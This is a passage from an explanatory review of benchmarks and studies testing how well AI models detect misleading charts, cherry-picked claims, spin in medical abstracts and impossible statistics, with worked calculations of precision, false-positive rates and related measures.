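| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Three examples | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| A definition | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| A definition and three examples | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Definitions helped most when a misleader's name was unclear. On "setting an arbitrary threshold", GPT-4o scored 0.35 with only the name, worse than guessing, and 0.81 with a definition and examples. In one such post, someone showed fewer than 500 daily cases in England and declared the virus "just gone". GPT-4V's certainty that the post set an arbitrary threshold was 0 with only the name and 100 with the definition. Among the design misleaders, GPT-4o with definitions scored 0.97 on dual axes but only 0.65 on truncated ones. A second value axis is easy to see, but a model has to read a number to tell whether an axis starts at zero.

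These scores do not translate into a false-positive rate, because AUC measures how well a model ranks posts, and the false-positive rate depends on the cut-off above which a detector flags them. Asking about a single named misleader also assumes somebody already suspects it.

### Misviz, a benchmark of real charts

The early tests used either few sound charts or a single subject. *Is this chart lying to me?*, by Tonglet and colleagues, published in final form in July 2026, introduced Misviz, a dataset of 2,604 real charts on many subjects. It covers 12 kinds of misleading design, and one chart can have up to three of them.

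| Misleader | What is wrong | Share of all charts |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Bars, slices or other shapes do not match their printed values | 32.6% |
| 3D effect | Depth makes sizes hard to compare | 14.0% |
| Truncated axis | The value axis starts above zero | 8.7% |
| Misused pie chart | The slices are not parts of one whole | 6.2% |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | Evenly spaced tick marks stand for unequal steps | 5.1% |
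| Dual axis | Two value axes have different scales | 3.0% |
| Inconsistent binning | Years, ages or the like fall into groups of unequal width | 2.8% |
| Discretised variable | A map splits a continuous quantity into a few colours | 1.9% |
| Misused line chart | A line joins unrelated categories, for example | 1.8% |
| Inappropriate order | Dates or other items are out of order | 1.5% |
| Inverted axis | An axis runs against the usual direction | 1.2% |
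| Inappropriate axis range | The axis covers too wide or too narrow a range | 1.1% |

Of the 2,604 charts, 1,791 (about 69%) are misleading. Of these, 353 came from the collection by Lo and colleagues and 964 from WTF Visualizations, a website of bad charts. The catalogue *I Came Across a Junk* had already sorted the website's charts by flaw, and the team matched its terms to those of Lo and colleagues by hand. The remaining 474 came from the Reddit forum for ugly charts. Paid crowdworkers read definitions of the 12 misleaders and labelled these charts, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each. The sound charts came from a Reddit forum for beautiful charts. Crowdworkers checked these too, with instructions to expect that most had no flaw.

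The choice of sources probably makes the task easier than it would be with charts from elsewhere, because people had posted the misleading charts to mock them and the sound ones to show them off. A detector could get part of its score by telling polished charts from ugly ones, without finding any flaw.

For training, the team also drew 57,665 synthetic charts from real data tables with the plotting library Matplotlib. (The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a different figure, 81,814.)

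### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a vision-language model with a prompt. The prompt includes the chart, the names and definitions of the 12 misleaders, and an instruction to list up to three of them or answer "no misleader". The team tested nine models from 2025 this way, without training them on the task.

A linter is a program that uses fixed rules to find likely mistakes, usually in code but here in charts. The Misviz linter works from a table of the labels and positions of the tick marks on each axis. If the lowest value on a vertical axis is above zero, it reports a truncated axis. If there are two vertical axes with different labels, it reports a dual axis. The linter has rules for only six of the 12 misleaders, and the team wrote them to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some flaws. If only an image is available, another program must first read the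 axes. The team used a version of DePlot that it had retrained on the synthetic charts.

A trained classifier converts the image into a list of numbers and passes them to a small neural network, which picks one of the 12 misleaders or none. A second version also receives the axis table. The team trained both versions on the labelled synthetic charts because there were too few real ones.

### What the detectors scored

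Tonglet and colleagues report recall and precision but no false-positive rate. The rate follows from those two figures and the share of misleading charts. If a share *b* of the charts is misleading, and a detector has recall *R* and precision *P*, its correct flags make up *bR* of all charts. Its false flags make up *bR*(1 − *P*)/*P*, and dividing this by the share of sound charts gives the false-positive rate:

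*F* = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

The table gives approximate rates, each calculated in the same way. For o3, the calculation is 0.901 × (0.134/0.866) × (0.69/0.31) = 0.31. "Exact set" is the share of misleading charts for which the detector named exactly the right misleaders.

| Detector | Recall, real charts | Precision, real charts | False-positive rate, real charts | Exact set, real charts | Exact set, synthetic charts |
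|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.1% | 86.6% | 31% | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 84.5% | 39% | 53.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 76.6% | 59% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Classifier with axis table | 92.0% | 74.6% | 70% | 12.3% | 69.5% |
| Linter with extracted axes | 20.4% | 63.1% | 27% | 6.6% | 47.6% |

The prompted models did best on real charts, and OpenAI's two models were far ahead of the others. Even o3 was much better at recognizing that something was wrong than at naming the problem. The exact-set score may understate its skill slightly, because some labels overlap. For example, a time axis that runs backwards could count as an inverted axis or an inappropriate order.

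The classifier identified the right flaw in most of the synthetic charts but seldom in the real ones. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that it can still detect whether a real chart is misleading, which is a simpler task. The evidence for this is thin, since the classifier labeled 72.8% of the real charts correctly, and labeling every chart misleading would have been correct for about 69%.

The linter also failed on real charts, where it flagged a larger share of the sound ones than of the misleading ones. This was mainly because the program that reads the axes was trained on Matplotlib charts and could not handle the variety of real designs. When the linter received the true axis tables for the synthetic charts, 99.7% of its flags were correct, but it found only 52.2% of the misleading charts. The team recommends linters and classifiers for people making a chart, since they have its data,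 and prompted models for charts found online.

### Where GPT-4.1 went wrong

The team examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on each set of charts.

| Cause of the error | Real charts | Synthetic charts |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied a definition | 14 | 13 |
| Misjudged the size of bars, slices or other shapes | 10 | 3 |
| Misread or overlooked part of an axis | 2 | 14 |
| Could not handle a complex chart | 2 | 0 |
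| Missed a 3D effect | 2 | 0 |

Almost half of the errors came from misapplied definitions, even though the prompt supplied them. GPT-4.1 reported a dual axis in charts that only had several lines. It also flagged pie charts because their values did not add up to 100, even though the labels were amounts rather than percentages. Such errors produce false alarms on sound charts, and better visual perception alone would not remove them.

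The models' other main problem on real charts was judging size. Misrepresentation, the most common flaw in Misviz, can be detected only by comparing the size of a shape with its printed value. A model that reads only the labels on the bicycle chart, 50 and 55, will not notice that one bar is twice as tall as the other. On the synthetic charts, the axes caused more trouble, partly because many charts had long axes with many tick marks. GPT-4.1 often overlooked uneven steps between those marks.

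Models also had trouble showing where a flaw was. The team asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best open model, to draw boxes around the misleading parts of charts. On average, the area shared by its boxes and the correct ones was 13.1% of the total area they covered together.

The same model was unreliable at labelling charts. The team had it label thousands of leftover images from Lo and colleagues' collection and checked ten images for each label by hand. The model was right about all ten images it had labelled as 3D, but only two of the ten it had labelled as having truncated axes and none of the ten it had labelled as misused line charts. Eight of the ten charts it had labelled as sound were sound.

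### Posts without a list of flaws

In April 2026, Blasilli and Angelini came closer to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot about a chart seldom supply definitions of 12 misleaders. They tested GPT-5.4 and 15 open models on 1,168 misleading COVID-19 posts and 1,168 sound ones from Lisnic and colleagues' collection. In the condition without hints, each model had to describe the chart and its caption, decide whether the chart was misleading, and point to the parts responsible.

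Blasilli and Angelini call the resulting judgements unprompted, which is a slight overstatement. The prompt named no particular error, but it mentioned that the chart might or might not be misleading and might contain distortions or manipulations. A user who only asks what a chart shows gives no such warning.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
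| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 0.682 | 0.231 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.9% | 28.9% | 63.3% | 0.558 | 0.215 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.9% | 91.6% | 51.7% | 0.677 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 50.2% | 0.668 | 0.048 |

Gemma 3 called practically every chart misleading, so its verdict carried almost no information. Its F1 score was nevertheless higher than that of Llama 4 Maverick, which did distinguish between the two groups to some extent. For this reason Blasilli and Angelini relied mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a detector's verdicts follow the true labels. It uses the numbers of misleading charts flagged (*TP*) and missed (*FN*), and of sound charts cleared (*TN*) and flagged (*FP*):

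MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

The result is 1 when every verdict is right, −1 when every verdict is wrong, and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A detector that flags misleading and sound charts at the same rate therefore scores 0, however high its recall. GPT-5.4 flagged 1,008 misleading posts and missed 160, and it cleared 389 sound posts and wrongly flagged 779. The numerator is 1,008 × 389 − 779 × 160, or 267,472, and the denominator is about 1,157,000, so the model scores 0.231.

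The 16 models had an average MCC of 0.113, and GPT-5.4 scored highest. Results were similar in a second run that asked about the author's intent instead of rhetorical technique. The average was 0.132, and GPT-5.4 again scored highest, at 0.211. Larger models tended to do better, but Kimi K2.5, the largest open model, flagged more than nine in ten of the sound posts as misleading.

Some of these false alarms may be defensible. The labels come from a list of 14 errors, so a post that misleads in some other way counts as sound, and people often disagree about which charts are deceptive. This could account for part of the 67%, but it would not make the model's flags much more useful. The models' explanations were no better at separating sound posts from misleading ones. When Blasilli and Angelini compared the explanations by meaning, those for the two groups were thoroughly mixed together, and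 they grouped by subject, such as one country's case numbers, more than by type of error.

The same models checked 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of deceptive charts collected by visualisation researchers. GPT-5.4 flagged more than 92% of them in both runs, while InternVL3.5, one of the better open models on the COVID-19 posts, flagged only about 30%. Gemma 3 flagged the most, at 99%, but every chart in the gallery is misleading, so the test doesn't measure how often a model wrongly flags sound charts.

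Why GPT-5.4 did so much worse on the posts than o3 did on Misviz is unclear. Only o3 was given a list of definitions. Its charts also had flaws visible in the drawing, while many of the posts had well-drawn charts with a reasoning error. Lalai and colleagues built a benchmark of charts with captions to test these two kinds of misleader separately. Precision also depends on the share of charts that are misleading. If 69% of the posts had been misleading, as in Misviz, GPT-5.4's precision would have been 74% instead of 56% with the same skill.

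### Rhetoric and intent

Blasilli and Angelini also asked the models how each chart misled and why its author might have made it that way. The models rated five kinds of rhetoric from 0 to 6: the choice of data (information access), the way the chart draws the data (mapping), the wording, the signs of a trustworthy source, and interactive features. They used the same scale to rate nine possible intents from the researchers' own taxonomy. For comparison, 11 visualisation experts each rated 12 charts, one for each common type of error, knowing which error each contained.

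The experts attributed design errors mainly to mapping, and reasoning errors more to the choice of data and the wording. Most of the models attributed every error to the choice of data, including truncated axes. Telling them that the chart was misleading hardly changed this. When the prompt also named the error, most models' ratings varied far more between errors, but only GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick clearly separated design errors from reasoning errors as the experts did.

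The models were worse at judging intent. The experts thought reasoning errors usually served to support a claim, while design misleaders more often came from an author who knew too little about charts. No model fully reproduced this pattern. Larger models were better at detection, but their ratings of intent varied less from error to error than those of smaller models, even when they were told the error. On the VisLies charts, the models gave much higher ratings to deliberate deception once they were told that a chart was misleading, although a chart being misleading is not in itself evidence of intent.

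The experts may have misjudged intent. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they had meant to do, and the experts rated their own knowledge of visual rhetoric at only 3.6 out of 7. The results show that models and experts judge intent differently, but not which are closer to the truth.

### Good readers that find the wrong flaws

A model can read ordinary charts very well and still be poor at checking them. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on both tasks. On newly drawn charts modelled on the VLAT test, the three models beat the human averages on most questions. Claude scored lowest at 80%, compared with 91% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Gemini, partly because it wrote long answers that the scoring program could not handle.

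For the second task, Seto and colleagues took 2,855 charts from Misleading ChartQA, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and asked the models to list every misleading element. In the prompt, they named and defined the possible misleading elements and told the models to return an empty list if they found none. They also removed the flaw from 285 of the charts to see what the models would report when a chart had no flaw.

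The score for each misleading chart was the Jaccard index, which is the number of misleaders in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number in either. If a chart's only flaw is a truncated axis and the model lists that and two other flaws, the score is 1/3. The charts covered 57 combinations of a misleader and a chart type. Claude's median score was 1 on 21 of them and 0 on 20. GPT-5.2's median was 1 on 6 and 0 on 17, and Gemini's was 1 on 2 and 0 on 10.

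Claude, the lowest scorer at reading charts, was therefore the best at finding their flaws. The main reason seems to be that it made fewer wrong accusations. Dividing the number of wrongly named misleaders by the number of charts gives these averages:

| Model | Wrongly named misleaders per misleading chart | Wrongly named misleaders per corrected chart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
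| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The models named about as many non-existent flaws in the corrected charts as in the misleading ones. These figures do not show how many corrected charts the models judged to be free of flaws, because a model could name several flaws in one chart.

The most common false alarm across the three models was that something in the chart was too small. Seto and colleagues point out that this is a matter of opinion and depends on the reader's eyesight and screen. Claude's most common false alarm was cherry-picking, which nobody can confirm or rule out from the image alone. When a list of possible flaws includes items like these, a model can report a flaw in almost any chart.

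### What a flag is worth when most charts are sound

Precision depends on what share of the charts are misleading. In Misviz the share is 69%, because the team looked for misleading charts. If the share were 5% and o3 checked 1,000 charts, it would catch 45 of the 50 misleading ones but also flag 31% of the 950 sound ones, or about 295. Only 45 of its roughly 340 flags, or 13%, would be correct. With its rates from the COVID-19 posts, GPT-5.4 would make about 677 flags, of which 43, or 6%, would be correct.

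In general, if a share *b* of the charts is misleading, the share of correct flags is

*bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

where *R* is the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. The collection by Lisnic and colleagues provides one real value for *b*. They found at least one error in 2,373 of their 9,958 posts, or 24%.

| Share of charts that are misleading | Correct flags, o3 | Correct flags, GPT-5.4 |
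|---|---|---|
| 69% (Misviz) | 87% | 74% |
| 50% (the balanced set of posts) | 74% | 56% |
| 24% (the original collection of posts) | 48% | 29% |
| 5% (an assumed figure) | 13% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the mix of charts changes, but they may not. Ordinary sound charts may be plainer than those on a forum for beautiful charts, so models may wrongly flag fewer of them. Recall would fall if ordinary misleading charts are subtler than the ones people post to mock, which they may be. The two columns also come from different tests, so they do not show that o3 detects misleading charts better than GPT-5.4.

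A detector with these error rates can still help sort charts. In the example of 1,000 charts, o3 clears about 660, and only 5 of those are misleading. Someone checking a large batch could start with the other 340. An ordinary reader who sees warnings on a third of all charts, nearly all of them false, would probably learn to ignore them.

If 5% of charts are misleading, a detector with o3's recall would have to flag fewer than 5% of the sound ones for half of its flags to be right. The linter flagged fewer than 1% of the sound synthetic charts when it had the true axis tables. But it flags every chart whose vertical axis starts above zero, and its near-perfect precision implies that hardly any sound chart in the synthetic set had such an axis. Real sound charts often have one, so the linter would raise more false alarms on them.

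## Can models spot cherry-picking and faulty inference from sound data?

Vision-language models are worse at finding errors in what a caption claims than at finding errors in how the chart shows the data. They often flag a misleading caption but name the wrong error. When language models summarise or weigh evidence in text, they often rely on slanted claims and impossible statistics that they can recognise as flawed when asked to check.

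### Separating the caption from the chart

In March 2026, Lalai and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,015 captioned charts, divided into four groups. They count a caption as misleading if it contains a reasoning error, and a chart as misleading if it contains a misleading design feature.

| | Sound chart | Misleading chart |
|---|---|---|
| Sound caption | 611 pairs, from the Reddit forum for beautiful charts | 1,110 pairs, from COVID-19 posts on Twitter and the Reddit forum for ugly charts |
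| Misleading caption | 793 pairs, from COVID-19 posts on Twitter | 501 pairs, with charts from the COVID-19 posts and captions by the researchers |

The COVID-19 posts came from Lisnic and colleagues' collection, and the benchmark uses the same seven design misleaders and seven reasoning errors. Three of the researchers wrote the captions for the last group, and each caption had to contain particular reasoning errors. One misleading caption celebrates 13,000 vaccinations in South Africa in a single day and concludes that herd immunity is "right around the corner".

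The eight models were GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 mini, three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) and three open Qwen models. Each model checked every pair twice, once for reasoning errors and once for design misleaders. Both times it received the chart, the caption and definitions of the seven errors, and had to list those that applied or answer "None".

Lalai and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

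F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a model finds 80% of the cherry-picked captions, but only 39% of the captions it flags as cherry-picked really are, its F1 is 2 × 0.39 × 0.80 / 1.19, or about 0.52. The team calculated F1 for each error and averaged the results, giving more weight to common errors.

The Gemini and GPT models had F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.54 when only the caption was misleading, and between 0.67 and 0.69 when only the chart was. The size of this gap is approximate because F1 depends on how common each error is, which differs between the two groups, but all eight models did worse on captions. The Qwen model with extra training on ordinary chart questions scored slightly lower overall than the same model without it.

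Gemini 3 Pro correctly cleared 46.6% of the fully sound pairs on both checks, and GPT-5 cleared 29.6%. The other Gemini and GPT models cleared between 4% and 16%. Many of the false alarms were about how the chart was drawn. On the caption check alone, Gemini 3 Pro cleared 83% of the sound pairs and GPT-5 cleared 62%. Models are also biased towards flagging errors in tests that don't give them a list of errors. Where most charts are sound, this bias makes most of their flags wrong.

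Even these figures may overstate the models' ability. Captions from the forum for beautiful charts probably contain less argument than the COVID-19 posts do. Captions that present a sound argument from a sound chart would be a harder test, but the benchmark has no separate group for them.

### Which reasoning errors the models found

The models' scores varied widely from one reasoning error to another. This table covers the whole benchmark:

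| Reasoning error | F1, Gemini 3 Pro | F1, GPT-5 | Precision, GPT-5 | Recall, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 0.71 | 0.68 | 56% | 85% |
| Arbitrary threshold | 0.51 | 0.56 | 64% | 50% |
| Cherry-picking | 0.48 | 0.53 | 39% | 80% |
| Data validity | 0.26 | 0.13 | 10% | 18% |
| Misrepresented study | 0.24 | 0.22 | 17% | 31% |
| Statistical nuance | 0.11 | 0.13 | 7% | 98% |
| Incorrect reading | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2% | 62% |

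No model scored above 0.18 on the "statistical nuance" error, which includes ignoring baselines, control groups and uncertainty. GPT-5 found 98% of cases, but it also reported the error in 91% of the misleading COVID-19 posts without that label and in 31% of the fully sound pairs.

Detection of cherry-picking has a similar problem, which is not apparent from the F1 of about 0.5. The next table shows how often each model reported cherry-picking in three kinds of pair. The first two columns cover the COVID-19 posts with sound charts and misleading captions.

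| Model | Cherry-picked posts | Posts with only other reasoning errors | Fully sound pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 38% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 58% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 69% | 16% |

The models rarely reported cherry-picking in the sound pairs, but they reported it almost as often in posts with other errors as in cherry-picked posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not distinguish between the two at all. So a report of cherry-picking from these models mostly means that a post's argument is flawed in some way. The models may also have reported it less often in the sound pairs partly because those were hobbyists' charts from Reddit, while the misleading posts were pandemic arguments from Twitter.

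Missing labels may partly explain the models' weak results on cherry-picking. Posts that infer cause from a curve often also show only a convenient stretch of it, and the people who labelled them may have recorded only the more obvious error. But the labellers could give a post several labels, and 317 of the 793 posts have more than one. The models were also much better at distinguishing posts with faulty causal inference from other misleading posts. Gemini 3 Pro reported this error in 71% of the posts that had it and 9% of the misleading posts that did not, and GPT-5 reported it in 83% and 21%.

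### Do models react to the wording?

Lalai and colleagues suggest that models do best on errors with recognisable wording, such as cause-and-effect language, which they can find without examining the data. One post in the benchmark reads, "The positive impact of the UK's vaccination efforts in one graph". The word "impact" makes the claim causal, regardless of what the chart shows.

The benchmark allows a rough test of this explanation, because some of its misleading captions are real posts and the researchers wrote others. People who set out to write a caption with an arbitrary threshold will probably state the threshold, while real posts often leave it implicit. For example, the post that declared the virus "just gone" after fewer than 500 daily cases in England includes no explicit threshold.

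The results for arbitrary thresholds fit the explanation well. The Gemini and GPT models found 79% to 93% of these errors in the researchers' captions, but only 9% to 16% in the real posts. Their F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.92 on the captions and 0.16 to 0.27 on the posts. Causal inference errors usually show in the wording of real posts too, and the models' recall for them was high in both groups.

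However, the two groups differ in other ways. For instance, the researchers' captions accompany misleading charts, while the real posts have sound ones. Lalai and colleagues did not run a stricter test that changed only the wording and kept the error and the chart the same. Still, their results suggest that benchmarks with errors written for the test may overstate how well models detect errors in real posts. Averaged over all seven reasoning errors, the same five models scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on the researchers' captions, about 0.15 higher than on the real posts.

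### Cherry-picking when the other evidence is available

A model often cannot confirm cherry-picking from a chart and its caption, because the evidence against the claim is elsewhere. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) therefore compares each news story with other outlets' coverage of the same event and looks for important statements the story left out. Its best model reached an F1 of about 0.89 at judging which statements are important, which is only one step in detecting cherry-picking.

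The fact-checking dataset *AVeriTeC* (2023) contains 4,568 real claims with evidence from the web and has four possible verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Early systems almost never got the last verdict right. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.069 on it. That system judged 41.5% of 200 claims correctly when it could use all four verdicts, while versions restricted to "supported" and "refuted" got about 71% right. Few claims called for the other two verdicts, so its developers decided that it was best never to use them. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports a near-zero F1 on the cherry-picking verdict, and an attempt to train a separate detector for it failed because less than 7% of the training claims had that label.

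Xu's *Cherry-pick Override* (June 2026) tested newer models on 150 claims with the fourth verdict. The prompt included the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected for and against each claim. It also explained when to answer "conflicting", gave three examples of that answer and told the models not to reduce a conflicting case to one side. GPT-5.6 Terra still answered "supported" or "refuted" for 29.3% of the claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 30.0%. Two open models, Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120b, did so for 21.3% and 48.0%. When the prompt only named the four verdicts, each of the four models gave a one-sided answer for 59% to 64% of the claims.

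Xu then asked the models, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained both real support for the claim and real evidence against it. They had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. They seldom found a conflict where there was none. When the evidence pointed one way and the model had judged the claim correctly, they said yes in only 8% and 12% of cases. So in about two thirds of these errors, the model could identify the conflict when someone asked about it directly. (The two open models did not answer this question reliably enough to allow a conclusion.)

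These results are only indirect evidence about cherry-picking, because the fourth verdict also covers honest disagreement between sources. Some of the one-sided answers are also defensible. For example, an expert might well reject the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Xu planned an independent check of the labels but did not complete it.

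### Misused studies and slanted abstracts

A false claim can cite a real study whose results are correct. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) built the MissciPlus dataset from 114 such cases, all about health. One claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study it cites found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced infection with a coronavirus, but only in cell cultures, so it did not show that either drug would cure a person.

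To refute such a claim, a model has to find the passage the claim is based on and then notice why that passage does not support it. GPT-4 was fairly good at the first step, picking a right passage from those annotators had examined 74% of the time, compared with 36% for a random choice. The second step was much harder. Fact-checking models struggled to refute the claims using passages from the studies, and Glockner and colleagues found that the passages could even mislead language models into accepting the false claims. Those models are now old, but GPT-5's F1 of 0.22 for misrepresented studies in the newer chart benchmark suggests that the problem persists.

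Authors can also slant their own results. Medical researchers call it spin when a report makes a treatment look more beneficial than the evidence warrants. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin. In one trial, cancer progressed after a median of 5.4 months with the new treatment and 3.4 months with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective". The rewritten one concluded that it was not more effective, and added that 35.4% of patients on the new treatment had died, compared with 33.5% on the old one.

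The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings were 3.38 points higher, on average, for the abstracts with spin. In the earlier study, the ratings of clinicians and cancer researchers were only 0.71 points higher. Part of the models' shift may be reasonable, since the abstracts rewritten without spin sometimes added unfavourable results, but the experts had read the same pairs of abstracts.

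When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were good at detecting spin rated treatments higher when the abstract contained it. Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average difference in ratings from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin reduced it only to 1.94.

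The slant also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries of the abstracts. Three of the models rated the treatments again from the summaries alone, and their ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had contained spin. No people rated the summaries, so it is unknown how much they would mislead a patient.

### Weighing a flawed statistic against other sources

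*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) tested whether models discount bad statistics when they combine several sources. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, and then gave its own estimate. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. In the key condition, one source disagreed with all the others and backed its estimate with a description of its method and with statistics that were either valid or impossible.

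For customer retention, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. The usual formula gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points on each side, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the one in the chat would need a sample of about eight million. For the advertising campaign, the impossible statistic was a *p*-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the test could not give a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. For the disease, it was a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements too unreliable to agree that closely.

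The measure of how far a model relied on the dissenting source is

(*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* the dissenting source's estimate and *c* the average of the others. The result is 0 if the model agrees with the majority and 1 if it agrees with the dissenter. In one case the others put retention at about 82%, the dissenting analyst put it at 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%. An estimate of 55% gives (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82.

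The first two columns of numbers show the average reliance on the dissenting source. The last two show how that reliance changed when the prompt listed the exact statistical checks that would expose the flaws.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Change with checklist, valid | Change with checklist, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
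| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | +0.24 | +0.12 |

Without the checklist, the models relied on impossible statistics almost as much as on valid ones. A tendency to follow the dissenter's number cannot fully explain this, because the models also rated that source as credible when they weren't asked for an estimate. When asked only which source was most credible, they chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when it gave only its estimate.

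The models did much better when they reviewed the claim on its own. All six noticed the impossible confidence interval at least 95% of the time. Five noticed the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. None noticed the impossible *p*-value more than 23% of the time. But all six also criticised every valid claim, so a reader can learn little about whether a statistic is sound from one of these models' critical reviews without checking the specific objection.

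Five of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and it shows that noticing a flaw did not always change the estimate. In 12% to 29% of the retention chats, they questioned the impossible interval, but in about half to three quarters of those cases they still endorsed the source. In the example above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

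Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 whether the statistics the model had read were valid. When the model had read only the claim, a classifier trained on one scenario could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another. When the model had read the whole chat, the classifiers did little better than chance. This suggests that the warning signal was missing when the models weighed the sources, rather than present but ignored, although it may have been there in a form that simple classifiers cannot detect.

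A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically changed little. Pradhan and Goley conclude that more specific instructions produce blanket scepticism, because when a model's trust in impossible statistics fell, its trust in valid ones usually fell too. Their figures are slightly more encouraging, since with the checklist the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, by 0.05 to 0.21. But writing such a checklist requires knowing in advance what is wrong.

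All the flawed statistics in this experiment were false, and a reader could have exposed them with a calculation or some knowledge of the field. A true but selective statistic contains no such error. Models that accept an impossible interval when they combine sources will probably also accept a growth figure with a cherry-picked starting year, but the experiment did not test that.

### Missing baselines and relative risks

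No published test appears to check whether models notice when a claim gives a relative risk without the absolute one, or a count without its denominator. This is surprising, because the effect on people is well known. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* notes that laypeople and health professionals find a treatment more convincing when they see the relative risk reduction instead of the absolute one.

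The closest evidence from charts is the low score for statistical nuance, but that category combines missing baselines with several other faults. A model that reports this category in nine out of ten misleading posts also hasn't shown that it can identify which number is missing.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on high-stakes decisions and described the same probability either as a chance of gain or as a chance of loss. The wording changed the kind of recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Most of these changes were between a definite recommendation and an uncertain one, and few were reversals. Converting the probabilities to a standard form first made the advice much more consistent.

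In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the question described losses instead of gains. Among students who answered the same questions after reading little or no extra information, the difference was 19 points. The comparison with students is loose because they always answered the gain questions first.

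These experiments show that wording can change a model's advice even when the numbers are equivalent. The phrase "90% survive" gives a model enough information to work out that 10% die, but if it reads only that a pill doubles the risk of thrombosis, it has to notice that the starting risk is missing and ask for it or look it up.

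## Do models make misleading charts when told to?

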